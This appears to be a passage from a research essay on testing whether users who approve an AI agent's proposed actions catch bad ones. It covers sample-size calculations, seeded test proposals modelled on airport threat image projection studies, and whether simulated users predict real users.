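If 59 people each see one bad proposal and all of them refuse, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true unsafe approval rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5%, all 59 would refuse 4.8% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048. The same claim requires 93 people if one approves, and 124 if two do. Claiming with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% requires 299 people, all of whom refuse.

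All of this assumes independent decisions. If one careful user refuses 59 bad proposals, the developer has learned a lot about that user and very little about anyone else. When each person makes several decisions, the number needed grows by a factor of roughly:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* is how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 to 1. With six decisions per person and a *ρ* of 0.2, the factor is 2, so the developer needs about 118 refusals instead of 59.

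Comparing two groups takes more. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about this many independent decisions:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Participants approved 32.5% of unsafe proposals with the log and 24.2% with the ledger. To detect a gap of that size, Hossain and colleagues would have needed about 460 independent decisions on unsafe proposals for each. They had 120 for each, from 20 people, so the uncertain result is unsurprising.

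For the proposed trial, suppose people approve 50% of rare bad proposals with the consequence screen, and questions cut this to 35%. The formula gives 167 decisions per group. If each participant faces 40 checks in two weeks, two of them on bad proposals, and *ρ* is again 0.2, each group needs about 100 people.

The researchers also have to show that the check doesn't stop people from approving good proposals. If people approve 86% of them, ruling out a fall of more than five percentage points takes about 595 independent decisions per group. Each participant makes 38 such decisions, but one person's decisions tend to be alike (*ρ* = 0.2), so each group needs about 132 people. Showing that the check does little harm therefore takes more participants than showing that it helps. Recruiting 150 people per group, or 600 in all, would allow for some dropouts. The value of *ρ* is a guess, and the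 researchers should replace it with an estimate from a small pilot.

### Seeded proposals in live use

Users' habits keep changing after a trial, and proposals are so rarely wrong that a developer could wait months to learn whether users still notice errors. To find out sooner, the developer can mix in seeded proposals, which are deliberately wrong and which the software never carries out, and see who refuses them.

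For years, airports have tested security officers with software that inserts recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. When an officer presses the button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fake. In the EU, officers who find too few of the fakes have to retrain.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these insertions, covering 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system put a fake into 2.9% of bags, and the officers knew it was measuring them. The researchers compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, a more realistic check in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through. Officers who found more fakes also found more real items. A rise of one standard deviation in the fake-image score went with nearly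 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

The score for fakes still overstated the officers' performance, as they caught a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%). The score for fakes also rose over the four years, perhaps because the officers improved or perhaps because they had come to recognise the images.

Scoring individuals reliably takes a lot of data. While the fakes were still reasonably hard, each officer needed about 100 insertions before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. Reaching 80%, which the researchers recommend if the score has consequences for the person, took 214 insertions on average. Someone who sees one seeded proposal a week would need about two years to reach 100. Developers should therefore use seeded proposals to judge the check across all users, not to rank individuals.

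#### Making them realistic

A fake is useful only if it resembles the real thing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 officers rate 600 of the images. By their ratings, 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items projected inside bags.

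*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers with 83 officers, found that without the visible flaws, officers would have found only about one percentage point fewer fakes. Leaving out the easiest bags made a bigger difference, lowering the detection rate by about ten points. For an agent, the equivalent of an easy bag would be a proposal to delete everything in the company. Nearly everyone would refuse it, so the developer wouldn't learn whether users notice a missing backup. Seeded proposals should copy mistakes that agents and users have made.

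#### Whether they keep people alert

Seeding bad proposals might also improve attention by making them less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in only 10% of the ordinary displays. In one experiment, adding displays that always contained one of the targets raised the share of targets found in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%.

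The benefit depended on what the extra displays contained. When all of them had a T, students got no better at finding an O. If that carries over, seeding only mistaken deletions would not help users catch payments to the wrong person. A developer would have to alternate among the main kinds of mistake, and an agent's mistakes differ from each other much more than letters on a screen do.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening didn't improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan. In an experiment in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also caused more false alarms. A developer who inserts test proposals should therefore also track how often users approve legitimate ones.

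Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in bias when people were told after every decision whether they had been right, presumably because they were nearly always told there had been nothing to find. An agent that replied "Correct, that was safe" to each approval could make users less watchful. It's better to give feedback only after a seeded proposal, when the agent can point out a mistake or confirm a good catch.

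#### The cost in trust

Fakes can mislead officers about real threats. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who only ever see fakes may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contained no fake. Some airports also reward or penalise officers for their scores, which gives them a reason to learn what fakes look like. However, Becker and colleagues cite research in which officers said the fakes made the job more engaging. None of this work measures how much officers trust the system, so the size of the harm is unknown.

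An agent's users would have good reason to suspect that a wrong proposal is a test. Suppose someone answers four checks a week, about 208 a year, and one in 200 of the agent's proposals is wrong. They would see about one real mistake a year. If the developer added deliberately wrong proposals at the airport's rate of 2.9%, they would also see about six fake ones, so most of the wrong proposals would be tests. Someone who knew that tests are never carried out might then approve a strange proposal without worrying.

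The developer can limit the damage by seeding test proposals less often, perhaps once or twice a year per user, and combining the results from many users. Users should agree to the tests in advance and learn right after each one that the proposal was a test. Employers shouldn't see individual results. The developer shouldn't run tests during an emergency, when a false alarm could lead someone to ignore a real one. The software that blocks a seeded proposal has to be separate from the agent, so that a mistaken approval can't delete anything.

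### Whether simulated users predict real ones

Testing a check on simulated users would be much cheaper, but there is little evidence that they predict what people do. CollabLLM suggests that simulated users can help to train a model, but it doesn't show that they get the same facts wrong or approve the same bad proposals as people do.

The biggest doubt about simulated users is whether they reproduce the way people's attention fades. A model reads its fiftieth confirmation prompt as thoroughly as its first unless instructed otherwise. Simulated users can therefore reveal a confusing question or a missing fact, but they are a poor way to find out whether people will keep reading the prompts after seeing many of them.

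Developers can test the prediction by running simulated users through the four screens that Hossain and colleagues compared and checking whether their unsafe approval rates match the volunteers'. If the simulated users had a 3% unsafe approval rate with every screen, they would be useless for choosing between the screens. They should also miss the same kinds of violations as the volunteers, such as those that depend on a chain of steps, where the ledger did no better than the log.

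A model may have been trained on the published study, though, and reproduce its results from memory. A fairer test is to record the simulated users' decisions before running a new trial with people, then compare them with people's decisions for each screen and each key fact. Running 10,000 simulated conversations gives a very precise estimate of what simulated users do, but if they are more attentive than real users, running more conversations won't correct the error.
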